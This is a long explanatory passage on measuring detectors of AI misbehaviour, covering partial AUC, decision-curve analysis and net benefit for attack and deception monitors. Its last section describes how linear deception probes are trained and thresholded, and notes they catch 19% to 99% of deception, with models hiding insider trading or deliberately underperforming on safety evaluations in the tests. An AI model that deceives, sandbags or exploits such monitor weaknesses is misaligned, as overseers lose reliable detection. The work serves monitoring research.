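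Another check is to remove the circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. In GPT-2, some attention heads become active on the Mary-and-John task only when the main ones are disabled, so a circuit can reproduce the behaviour even though the model can do the task without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour, and the effect of removing the circuit, for circuits of attention heads on 15 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner and MAttr were almost equal on faithfulness, with average CRS values of 0.59 and 0.58, but JuntaLearner scored higher on the effect of removal, 0.65 to 0.55. They attribute the difference to training, because MAttr learns by replacing everything outside the circuit, as in the faithfulness test, while JuntaLearner learns by replacing the circuit itself.

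### Random circuits of the same size

A faithfulness of 0.8 would mean little if random sets of 1,000 edges could also reach it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore compares each of its circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. All 75 circuits ranked above all of their random counterparts. A circuit no better than random would do this about 1% of the time, so luck could not explain all 75 results.

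This control is more useful for rejecting a bad circuit than for choosing between good ones. In Huang and Chan's uncorrected tests, random word scores beat several attribution methods, partly because half of a film review usually contains enough to judge it. Random circuits are much easier to beat. The CMD scores on MIB suggest that a random half of a model's edges recovers almost none of its behaviour, probably because a task depends on chains of connections and a random selection breaks most of them. To show that a new method is worth using, researchers should also compare it with an existing method that takes little compute, such as plain EAP, at the same number of edges.

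## What does a partial area keep, and what does it lose?

A partial area averages a curve over only part of its horizontal axis, so it can leave out false-positive rates too high to use or circuits too large to read. It still combines many settings into one number. But someone has to choose the range, and that choice can change which method scores best.

### Calculating and rescaling it

With ROC(f) again for the true-positive rate at false-positive rate f, the partial AUC between two false-positive rates f₁ and f₂ is

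pAUC = ∫ ROC(f) df, taken from f₁ to f₂.

McClish (1989) suggested calculating this area over a range chosen in advance in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*. Usually f₁ is zero and f₂ is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average true-positive rate within it. For a range of 0 to 10%, this average is also the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt from the highest-scoring tenth.

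The raw area is hard to interpret because its maximum is the width of the range. McClish's standardisation puts it on a more familiar scale:

standardised pAUC = ½ × [1 + (pAUC − min) / (max − min)].

Here min is the area under the chance diagonal within the range, (f₂² − f₁²)/2, and max is the area for a perfect detector, f₂ − f₁. Chance therefore scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *pROC*, a guide to their software for ROC curves, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) try to predict poor recovery in 141 patients who had had a bleed around the brain, with a specificity of at least 90%. A standard neurological scale had a raw area of 3.1%, where chance would give 0.5% and a perfect detector 10%, so its standardised area was 63.7%.

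A standardised area looks like an ordinary ROC AUC but isn't a ranking probability. The two share only the values for chance and perfection, although *omicsNPC*, which describes a method for analysing genetic data, interprets them the same way. Over false-positive rates of 0 to 10%, a detector that catches nothing still gets a standardised area of 0.47. Raw and standardised areas are also easy to mix up. According to *sklearn.metrics.roc auc score*, the documentation for a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the function returns the standardised area whenever the user sets a maximum false-positive rate.

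### How the range changes the winner

Detectors A and B, whose curves cross at a false-positive rate of 7.6%, show how much the range matters.

| False-positive rates included | Raw area, A | Raw area, B | Standardised, A | Standardised, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 0.0035 | 0.0005 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0 to 10% | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0 to 20% | 0.1420 | 0.1428 | 0.839 | 0.841 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.845 | 0.925 | 0.845 | 0.925 |

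A has the larger partial area over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, but B's is slightly larger over 0 to 20%. The lead changes when the upper limit reaches about 19.6%, well after the curves cross, because B's gains past the crossing must first offset its smaller area at low false-positive rates. Either range could sound reasonable, so developers could cherry-pick a range as easily as an operating point.

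A partial area can also favour the wrong detector for someone who already knows her operating point. An auditor who plans to run at a 10% false-positive rate might choose A because it has the larger area from 0 to 10%, even though at 10% A catches 73% of attacks and B catches 95%. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes McClish's own example, which compared readings of CT scans with and without the patient's clinical history. The difference was significant at a false-positive rate of 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

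On one dataset, Gao found that adding a model's activations to a monitor's other information raised the true-positive rate by 26 percentage points at a 5% limit on false positives. At a 10% limit the gain was less clear, at 8 points with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 22. An average over the whole range of false-positive rates would not show how much the gain depends on the limit.

Researchers should therefore justify the range on grounds other than the data, and fix it before they see any results. *The partial area under the summary ROC curve* (2005) warns that comparisons between tests become harder when the observed data determine the range. Sometimes the study design determines it instead. In *Ready to ROC?*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025) describe a fair police line-up with one innocent suspect and five stand-ins. Only a wrong identification of the suspect counts as a false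 positive, so even a witness who always picks somebody has a false-positive rate of at most one in six. *omicsNPC* uses only specificities above 90% because laboratories can afford follow-up experiments on just a few genes. *Stemma* (2026), a study of how to tell whether one language model derives from another, uses a range of 0 to 5% and also reports the true-positive rate at 1%, which is a sensible precaution.

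### Requiring a minimum true-positive rate

An ordinary partial area includes parts of the curve where a detector misses too many attacks to be useful. One way round this is to start the range at the false-positive rate where the curve first reaches an acceptable true-positive rate. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, object that the range then starts in a different place for each detector and that the area still includes the region below the minimum acceptable true-positive rate.

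Suppose the auditor wants to catch at least 50% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A reaches 50% at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and B reaches it at 5.3%. If each method's area is measured from that point up to the 10% limit, A's is 0.032 larger than B's, but 72% of the difference comes from the space below the 50% line. Yang and colleagues' two-way partial AUC counts only the area under the curve that is above the minimum true-positive rate and at or below the maximum false-positive rate. It gives A 0.020 and B 0.011.

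If the minimum detection rate rises to 80%, A scores zero, because it doesn't catch 80% of attacks until its false-positive rate is 34%. B scores 0.0012 out of a possible 0.02, so it ranks higher even though A has the larger ordinary partial area.

Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC*, give a quick way to calculate it from areas that most software already reports:

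two-way area = P_spec + P_sens − (AUC − sensitivity minimum × specificity minimum).

P_spec is the ordinary partial area, and P_sens is the area to the right of the curve between the minimum sensitivity and 100%. For B, the formula gives 0.0475 + 0.1587 − (0.925 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.0012. The formula works only if the curve enters the permitted region. A's curve does not, so the formula would give 0.0087 instead of the true value of zero, and A would wrongly rank first.

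Some users have limits on both rates. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's requirement that rapid antigen tests for Covid-19 have a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 97%. Gao required monitors for AI agents to catch at least 80% of real cases at both the 5% and 10% limits. One monitor had an ROC AUC of 0.957 but failed because it caught only 64% and 74% at those limits.

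### Treating positives and negatives alike

Carrington and colleagues have a different complaint. The full ROC AUC is the average sensitivity over all specificities and also the average specificity over all sensitivities. The ordinary partial area keeps only the first meaning, because it uses the negatives just to set the limits of the range. Their concordant partial AUC takes half of each:

pAUC_c = ½ ∫ ROC(f) df + ½ ∫ [1 − ROC⁻¹(t)] dt.

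The first integral runs over the chosen false-positive rates, and the second runs over the true-positive rates that the curve covers in that range. ROC⁻¹(t) is the false-positive rate at which the detector catches a share t of attacks. If a curve is cut into pieces, the concordant areas of the pieces add up to the full ROC AUC, so they show how much each piece contributes.

Over 0 to 10%, A's concordant area is 0.395 and B's is 0.475, so B scores higher on the range where A had the larger ordinary area. B's curve reaches 95% in this range and A's only 73%, and the second integral is larger for a curve that climbs further. The 0.08 difference equals B's lead in full ROC AUC, so the measure assigns that entire lead to the first 10% of the axis. When the range starts at zero and is narrow, the result depends mainly on the true-positive rate at its upper end. The auditor may want that rate, but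 she could read it directly from the curve.

### Statistical power

A partial area relies on fewer cases than the full area. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a range of 0 to 1%, only the ten that score highest determine where the range ends and how the curve rises within it. In Robin and colleagues' example, the raw area was 3.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%.

This is why Parodi and colleagues preferred the full area for their ovarian cancer genes, whose curves had a regular shape and differed significantly only in full area. The partial area gave stronger evidence of a difference between two blood markers for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 52 patients with the disease and 117 people without it. One marker's curve was clearly irregular. The difference was barely significant for the full area (p = 0.043) but highly significant at specificities above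 80% (p < 0.001). Carrington and colleagues describe a similar result for mammograms, where a computer significantly outperformed radiologists at sensitivities above 90% (p = 0.03) but not over the whole curve (p = 0.21).

Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015) say in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve* that one reason researchers don't use partial areas more often is a "perceived" loss of efficiency when the curves do not cross. Restricting the area to a range discards data, but it also removes regions where two detectors are equally good, so statistical power can rise or fall. An auditor interested in very low false-positive rates will need many harmless prompts whichever measure she uses.

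### Subjective limits and the costs of errors

Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, find the partial area "somewhat unsatisfying" because its limit is subjective, and suggest average precision instead. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and average precision averages it over all true-positive rates. This gives more weight to the start of the ROC curve without a cut-off, but the result depends on prevalence. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, A's average precision is 0.889 and B's is 0.892. With 1,000 harmless prompts for every attack, A's is 0.047 and B's is 0.009. A researcher who uses a balanced test set has therefore made a choice, perhaps without noticing, that matters as much as a cut-off.

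*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the more basic objection that partial areas have "no decision-analytic basis". Whether a given specificity is tolerable depends on the prevalence and on how many cases the test catches. At a 1% false-positive rate, only 7 of A's 107 alarms are correct if there are 10 attacks among 10,000 harmless prompts, but 700 of its 800 alarms are correct if there are 1,000 attacks. Reviewers might give up on the detector in the first case and want a looser limit in the second. Van Calster and colleagues also object that a partial area mixes up how well a model separates cases with how useful it is, since a limit on false positives involves a judgment about how much harm they do without stating it.

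Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, deal with part of this objection by deriving the permitted region from the lowest acceptable precision and the largest number of alarms that staff can handle. If a is the minimum precision and π is the prevalence, the detector must satisfy

TPR ≥ [a(1 − π) / ((1 − a)π)] × FPR.

They cite a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea, whose median answer for the minimum acceptable precision was 28.5%. If 1% of prompts are attacks, that precision requires a true-positive rate at least 39.5 times the false-positive rate. A meets this condition up to a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. B never does, because its true-positive rate is at most 9.5 times its false-positive rate. The auditor may find it easier to say how many wasted reviews she can accept per real attack than to choose a false-positive rate.

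Which method has the best partial area still depends on the limits chosen. Ratigan and colleagues re-examined three scores that warn hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating, using published curves from 362,926 hospital stays. They found that each score was best under some combination of limits. NEWS, which an earlier study had ranked above the other two, was best once staff could respond to alarms for more than 5% of cases.

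Ratigan and colleagues' measure also averages over a range of error costs, which an ordinary partial area ignores. They used both measures to choose among more than 140 models that predict deaths in hospital, with the same limits on precision and alarms. Under loose limits, the model chosen by partial area had an average cost of 0.303 on one dataset, against 0.261 for the model chosen by their measure, on a scale where getting every case wrong would cost 1. Under strict limits, both measures chose the same model. Ratigan and colleagues attribute this to the curves crossing less at low false-positive rates. If attack detectors behave similarly, ignoring costs within a narrow range may do little harm, though choosing the range still implies something about costs.

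### Could faithfulness curves use the same restriction?

For attributions, some researchers already average over part of the curve. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* averages over explanations containing 10% to 50% of the words. One could similarly average a circuit's faithfulness only over sizes small enough for a person to read. The case for doing so here is inferred from how the curves work, not from experiments.

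A partial area seems less sensitive to the choice of axis, because a narrower range leaves less room for the axis to change the result. In Elimadi's figures for the standard and robust versions of GPT-2, the choice of axis decided which model had the larger area over the full range. If we include only circuits of 128 to 1,000 edges, the standard model leads on both axes, with an average faithfulness of 0.51 against 0.40 on the logarithmic axis and 0.63 against 0.55 on the linear one.

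A minimum faithfulness could play the same role as the minimum true-positive rate in the two-way area. With Elimadi's minimum of 85%, the robust model does better over the same circuit sizes. But only the 1,000-edge circuits reach that minimum, so the area adds almost nothing to a direct comparison at 1,000 edges.

McClish's standardisation would need changes to work on faithfulness curves. The chance line is the same diagonal for every ROC curve, but the faithfulness of a random circuit has to be measured for each model and task. A perfect score is also harder to define, since faithfulness can exceed 1. The area under a faithfulness curve can't be read as a ranking probability, because the curve doesn't compare cases with controls.

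Straight lines between measured points are also less meaningful for circuits than for ROC curves. An auditor can reach any point on a line between two ROC points by choosing at random which of the two thresholds to apply to each prompt. But a point halfway between a 512-edge circuit and a 1,000-edge circuit doesn't correspond to any tested circuit, and a real circuit of that size could be more or less faithful than both. An upper limit on edges is also harder to justify than a false-positive limit. An auditor can count how many alarms her staff review in a day, but the number of edges a person can understand depends on the circuit and the person.

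## How does decision-curve analysis choose the operating point?

Decision-curve analysis starts from the number of false alarms an auditor would accept to catch one more attack. That number determines the best operating point on each detector's ROC curve, and the detector's score at that point is called its net benefit. To calculate it, the auditor has to state how she weighs the harm of false alarms against that of missed attacks, a judgement that is left implicit when she chooses limits for a partial area under the curve.

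### From harms to a threshold

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the method from a single decision. Suppose a prompt has probability p of being an attack. Reviewing it gains P if it is an attack and loses L if it is harmless, so a review is worthwhile when pP is greater than (1 − p)L. The two sides are equal at the threshold probability, t:

t / (1 − t) = L / P, or t = L / (L + P).

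If catching one attack is worth 99 wasted reviews, L/P is 1/99 and t is 1%. The auditor should review any prompt that has more than a 1% chance of being an attack. She doesn't have to value either outcome separately, because t depends only on the ratio.

Net benefit adds up the catches, subtracts the false alarms at this exchange rate, and divides by the number of cases, N:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t) = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t/(1 − t),

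where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and π is the prevalence. The unit is catches. A net benefit of 0.0006 is as good as catching 60 attacks in every 100,000 prompts with no false alarms.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It includes two baselines that need no detector. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everything has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t). A detector is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve is above both.

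Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give an example with 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Biopsying only those 72 would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three cancers. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10% and counts nine unnecessary biopsies as equal to one cancer found. Per 100 men, using the marker then has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, and biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7, so the doctor should ignore the marker. At a threshold of 20%, where four unnecessary biopsies equal one cancer found, using the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.25.

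### Detectors A and B on a decision curve

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, so 100,000 prompts include 100 attacks. At the corner of its ROC curve, detector A catches 70 of them and raises 999 false alarms. Detector B catches 95 and raises 9,990.

| Threshold probability | False alarms worth one catch | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.00060 | −0.00006 | −0.00909 |
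| 0.28% | 360 | 0.00067 | 0.00067 | −0.00178 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.00069 | 0.00085 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1%, B is slightly worse than having no monitor, because its 95 catches are worth 9,405 false alarms and it raises 9,990. At 0.1%, B is the better detector. Switching from A to B gains 25 catches and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 360 per extra catch, so B is better than A if the auditor would accept more than that many false alarms for each extra catch.

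Flagging everything is best at thresholds below 0.006%, B is best from 0.006% to 0.28%, A is best from 0.28% to 6.5%, and flagging nothing is best above 6.5%. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains limits of this kind. A detector beats flagging nothing when the share of real cases among those it flags is higher than the threshold. That share is 6.5% for A and 0.94% for B. A detector beats flagging everything when the share of real cases among those it leaves unflagged is lower than the threshold. Of the 89,915 prompts B leaves unflagged, five are attacks, or 0.006%.

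Rousson and Zumbrunn also show how to find the best operating point on an ROC curve. It is the point where the slope of the curve equals

[(1 − π)/π] × [t/(1 − t)].

With one attack in 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 1%, the required slope is 10.1. A's curve has a slope of 70 before its corner and 0.3 after it, so the corner is the best point. B's slopes are 9.5 and 0.06, both below 10.1, so B should be left switched off. At a threshold of 0.1% the required slope is 1, and both detectors should run at their corners. The analysis therefore determines the false-positive rate. The auditor's original 1% limit on false positives suits a threshold of 1%, but at a threshold of 0.1% she ought to accept a rate of 10%.

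Running a detector can have drawbacks of its own, and Vickers and colleagues subtract these too. They ask how many tests a doctor would be willing to do to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30, they subtract 1/30 from the net benefit. By the same reasoning, A is worth running at a threshold of 1% only if the auditor would be willing to scan at least 1,670 prompts with a perfect detector to find one attack. She probably would, since a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

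### Who needs an exchange rate

Not every auditor needs to state a threshold. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) match measures to decisions by asking whether people can decide each case separately or have a fixed quota of cases they can act on, and whether they know the threshold (or the quota) when they choose a detector.

| | Cases decided separately | Fixed quota |
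|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit; accuracy if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall within the quota |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log loss | ROC AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Log loss is similar but penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

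With a quota, the exchange rate makes no difference to the choice. Suppose a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and staff always review exactly K cases. If there are M real cases, the total cost is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(M − TP) = cK + (1 − c)M − TP.

Only TP differs between detectors, so the best detector finds the most real cases within the quota. If the auditor's staff can review 1,069 alarms per 100,000 prompts, A finds 70 attacks and B about 10. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a fixed quota is almost the same as a fixed false-positive rate. Comparing the detectors at a 1% false-positive rate is then enough, and net benefit adds nothing. The auditor needs an exchange rate once she can hire more reviewers and has to decide how many are worth hiring.

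Flores and colleagues used a language model to check 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for the evaluation measures they reported. More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at two of the conferences used accuracy, which weights misses and false alarms equally. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or log loss, although Flores and colleagues consider separate decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common situation in practice. That situation may be less common in AI monitoring, where the review team often has a fixed size.

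### Averaging over a range of thresholds

An auditor may know only roughly what a catch is worth. Vickers and colleagues say a plausible range is enough. Their example is a urologist who chooses a range of 5% to 20% for prostate biopsies. He thinks few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. A risk below 5% is no higher than the average 70-year-old man's, and biopsies themselves cause infection in about 4% of men. If one detector has the highest curve over the whole range, the auditor doesn't need a more precise value. But if curves cross within the range, as A's and B's do at 0.28%, somebody has to decide how to weigh one part of it against another.

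In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) warn against using the Brier score to combine thresholds. In their example, 20% of patients have a dangerous disease with a mild treatment. One test has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and the other has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Both have a ROC AUC of 0.725. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.14 for the specific test and 0.41 for the sensitive one, because most patients are healthy. At a threshold of 5%, net benefit is higher for the sensitive test (0.169 against 0.098), which is the right choice when missing the disease is much worse than treating a healthy patient. At 20% the two tests tie. The example doesn't independently show that net benefit is the right measure, since a threshold of 5% already assumes that a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless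 treatment. Assel and colleagues accept this and say that clinical judgement is built into the measure.

Flores and colleagues agree that the ordinary Brier score is unsuitable here, but they blame the range it covers. With the threshold probability c as the relative cost of a false alarm, Hand's formula for the expected loss per case becomes

R(c) = c(1 − π)FPR + (1 − c)π(1 − TPR).

The Brier score is twice the average of R(c) over every threshold from 0 to 1, so half its weight goes to thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range from a to b:

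2 × average R(c) = 1/(b − a) × average of [(y − clip(s))² − (y − clip(y))²].

Here s is the predicted probability and y is the outcome. "Clip" raises any number below a to a and lowers any number above b to b. If the range is 1% to 5%, predictions of 40% and 90% both become 5%, because both would trigger an alarm at every threshold in the range. A second version uses log loss with the same clipping and spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold, so it gives low thresholds more weight.

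Flores and colleagues tested the idea on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Two of the models used logistic regression, one with breast density as an input and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the team adjusted one of these during training to suit a threshold of 2%.

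| Model | ROC AUC | Brier score, all thresholds | Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, adjusted to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model has by far the worst ordinary Brier score but the best score over the thresholds that doctors use. This second ranking holds under moderate changes to the range of thresholds and reverses only when the range becomes much wider. However, the researchers adjusted the model to a threshold inside the range they then used to judge it, and their table omits the baselines of giving the drug to everyone and to no one. The case shows that the choice of range can reverse a ranking, but a doctor would also need those baselines to know whether the model is worth using.

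Flores and colleagues also reran Assel's comparison and averaged over thresholds from 5% to 20%. The order matched the ranking by net benefit at 5%, except that treating everyone dropped one place, because it does well at 5% but has a net benefit of zero at 20%. The rerun doesn't fully reproduce the original. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk (0.17 against 0.15), which should not happen when both rank patients identically. In Assel's own table, the well-calibrated model has the better score (0.139 against 0.154).

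Even an average over a narrow range of thresholds depends on how the thresholds are weighted. Suppose the auditor thinks one catch is worth between 199 and 999 false alarms, which corresponds to thresholds from 0.5% to 0.1%. A has the lower average loss when the weights are even on the threshold probability (0.00033 against 0.00035 for B), but B has the lower average loss when they are even on the log odds (0.00030 against 0.00032 for A). Which version of GPT-2 had the larger area under its faithfulness curve also depended on whether the axis was linear or logarithmic.

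### Decision curves and cost curves

Computer scientists use a similar plot called a cost curve, which shows expected loss against the relative cost of the two errors. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the decision curve, concentrating on the Brier curve, a cost curve for the rule that raises an alarm whenever the predicted probability reaches the threshold. Net benefit equals π − R(t)/(1 − t), where π is the proportion of positive cases and R(t) is the expected loss at threshold t. At a given threshold, t and π are the same for every detector, so the detector with the highest net benefit also has the lowest loss.

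Net benefit and the Brier curve can disagree across thresholds. Net benefit gives a catch the same value at every threshold, but treats a false alarm as more harmful as the threshold rises. The Brier curve keeps the combined harm of a miss and a false alarm constant, so a miss becomes less harmful as a false alarm becomes more harmful. Millard and colleagues compare lifestyle advice with lifestyle advice plus statins, for which doctors use a higher threshold, and find that neither assumption fits. They conclude that anyone who combines results across thresholds should work out the harms of both errors for the case at hand. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a weighted area under a rescaled decision curve, reported alongside the curve.

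For rare attacks, this disagreement hardly matters compared with the weights given to different thresholds. The two approaches differ by the factor 1 − t, which changes by less than 1% between thresholds of 0.1% and 1%.

### The 2025 medical guidance

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), a guidance paper on evaluating medical prediction models, reviews 32 measures and calls four items essential: the ROC AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. A calibration plot shows whether, for example, 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the disease.

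In the preprint of this guidance, Van Calster and colleagues defend the ROC AUC as a clear measure of how well a model separates cases from controls, but say that no AUC value makes a model useful. Their example is a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an ROC AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery. They also say that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to justify using a model in practice. A report on detectors A and B that followed this advice would give both AUCs and the decision curve, and the auditor should choose from the curve.

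### Could AI auditors use it?

No published safety evaluation of an AI model appears to use decision-curve analysis. Researchers usually set a target for one kind of error or optimise a standard score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, treats the risks of false alarms and missed detections separately. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) picks its alarm threshold with F0.5, a score that favours precision over recall by a fixed amount, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does.

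*RESCUE* (2026), the closest related study, examines monitors that interrupt a robot when they predict that it will fail. It calculates the break-even false-alarm rate, at which the interruptions do as much harm as good. One monitor detected 88% of failures and had a break-even rate of 1.01%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. On a second robot model, the monitor's break-even rate was 0.45% and its actual rate was 7.04%. Both monitors were therefore worse than having no monitor, just as B is worse than having none at a threshold of 1%. In computer security, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) derives its alert threshold from the relative harm of the two types of error, using the same formula as the threshold probability.

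The method is hard to use on AI models partly because nobody knows how common misaligned behaviour is. Test sets often contain about as many bad cases as good ones, so they don't show how common bad cases are in real use. Rousson and Zumbrunn face the same problem in medical studies that recruit extra patients with the disease. They take the true-positive and false-positive rates from the study and repeat the analysis over a plausible range of prevalences. The next table shows this analysis for A and B at a threshold of 1%, with net benefit in catches per 100,000 prompts.

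| Prevalence | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −3 | −92 | No monitor |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | −6 | A |
| 1 in 100 | 690 | 850 | B |

The best choice changes at each step, so an auditor who knows the prevalence only to within a factor of 100 can't choose on this basis. But at this exchange rate B is better if more than about 1 prompt in 276 is an attack, and reviewing a few thousand random prompts might show whether attacks are that common.

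The harms are also hard to quantify. They depend on what happens after an alarm, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) points out about probes that watch AI agents for information leaks. An alarm that sends one action to a reviewer takes a little time, whereas an alarm that halts the agent can waste a whole task and so calls for a stricter threshold. The value of a catch is even harder to state. Doctors from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same ovarian surgery, which means the number of false positives they would accept per catch varied roughly thirteenfold. Estimates of the harm from a deceptive AI model could easily differ by much more. Net benefit also counts every catch equally, although one jailbreak might produce an insult and another instructions for a weapon.

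The best operating point depends on the product of prevalence and harm in the slope formula, so uncertainties about the two multiply. Detector A is best when that product is between 2.8 and 70, a 25-fold range. If the auditor is unsure of each quantity by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of 100, and no single detector can be best across that whole range.

Uncalibrated scores are a smaller problem. A standard decision curve treats the score as a probability and raises an alarm when it reaches t, so poor calibration can greatly reduce net benefit. In Assel's examples, two models rank patients identically, but at a threshold of 20% the well-calibrated one has a net benefit of 0.072, while the other, which severely underestimates risk, has 0.008. Millard and colleagues suggest also plotting the best net benefit the model could reach with recalibrated scores, to show how much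 of the loss is recoverable. An auditor with enough labelled cases can avoid probabilities by finding the best alarm level from the slope of the ROC curve. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that scores need to be accurate only around the thresholds in use. Even that takes a lot of data when attacks are rare, because among 3,600 prompts with a true risk of 0.28%, only about ten would be attacks.

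*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) limits decision-curve analysis to questions in which a predicted risk leads to a clearly specified action, such as a further test. Most explanations, like a highlighted film review or a circuit diagram, don't meet this condition because they don't output a probability or recommend an action. But a person who reads an explanation can make a yes-or-no decision, and researchers can calculate net benefit from those decisions too. They could give auditors explanations from different methods, ask them whether to block a model's release, and count the correct and incorrect decisions to block. They could then subtract a penalty for the auditors' time, as Vickers and colleagues do for a scan. This would score the explanations by the decisions they lead to, but it would require many models whose flaws the researchers already knew.

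## How well do deception probes do at a fixed false-positive rate?

In tests with the false-positive rate set at 1%, deception probes have caught between 19% and 99% of deceptive behaviour, although the ROC AUC was at least 0.96 in every test. That rate is also hard to maintain. A threshold that flags about 1% of one set of harmless conversations can flag more than 10% of another set, or of the same set after the developer updates the model.

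### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Much later work starts from the probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). One of the recipes, which *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends, needs only a list of simple facts. The researcher feeds the model the same reply twice, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after instructions to pretend to be an honest person and once after instructions to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the activations comes from the instructions. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens to stop the probe from relying on whether the finished statement is true.

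A logistic regression then learns to tell the two versions apart. To score a new response, the probe computes

score = b + (1/n) × Σ w · hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the activation at token j, n is the number of tokens, and w and b are the weights and constant that the regression learned.

After training the probe, the researcher sets its false-positive rate by choosing a threshold based on its scores on ordinary conversations. This step needs no examples of deception, so anyone with access to the model's activations can repeat it on their own conversations.

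### The 95% to 99% result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such simple material would work in more realistic settings. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, in scenarios where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The ROC AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of chats unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

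Their caution seems right, partly because the two results use different non-deceptive examples. The area under the curve measures how well the probe separates deceptive from honest responses in the test scenarios, while the 1% false-positive rate is for ordinary chats. An honest answer about share trading is probably more similar to a lie about share trading than an ordinary chat about a recipe is, so the false-positive rate on honest answers in those scenarios could be well above 1%. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and that in later tests such probes flagged fiction and role-play.

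The catch rate may also be lower on some kinds of deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction on role-playing scenarios that caught 86.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, with an area under the curve of 0.963. It says these figures match the original ones, although 86.7% is below the 95% to 99% range.

Even at the top of that range, false alarms would outnumber catches by about ten to one if one chat in 1,000 were deceptive.

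### High areas with weak detection

If honest and deceptive scores both followed bell curves of the same width, the area would fix the catch rate at every false-positive rate f:

TPR = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(f)),

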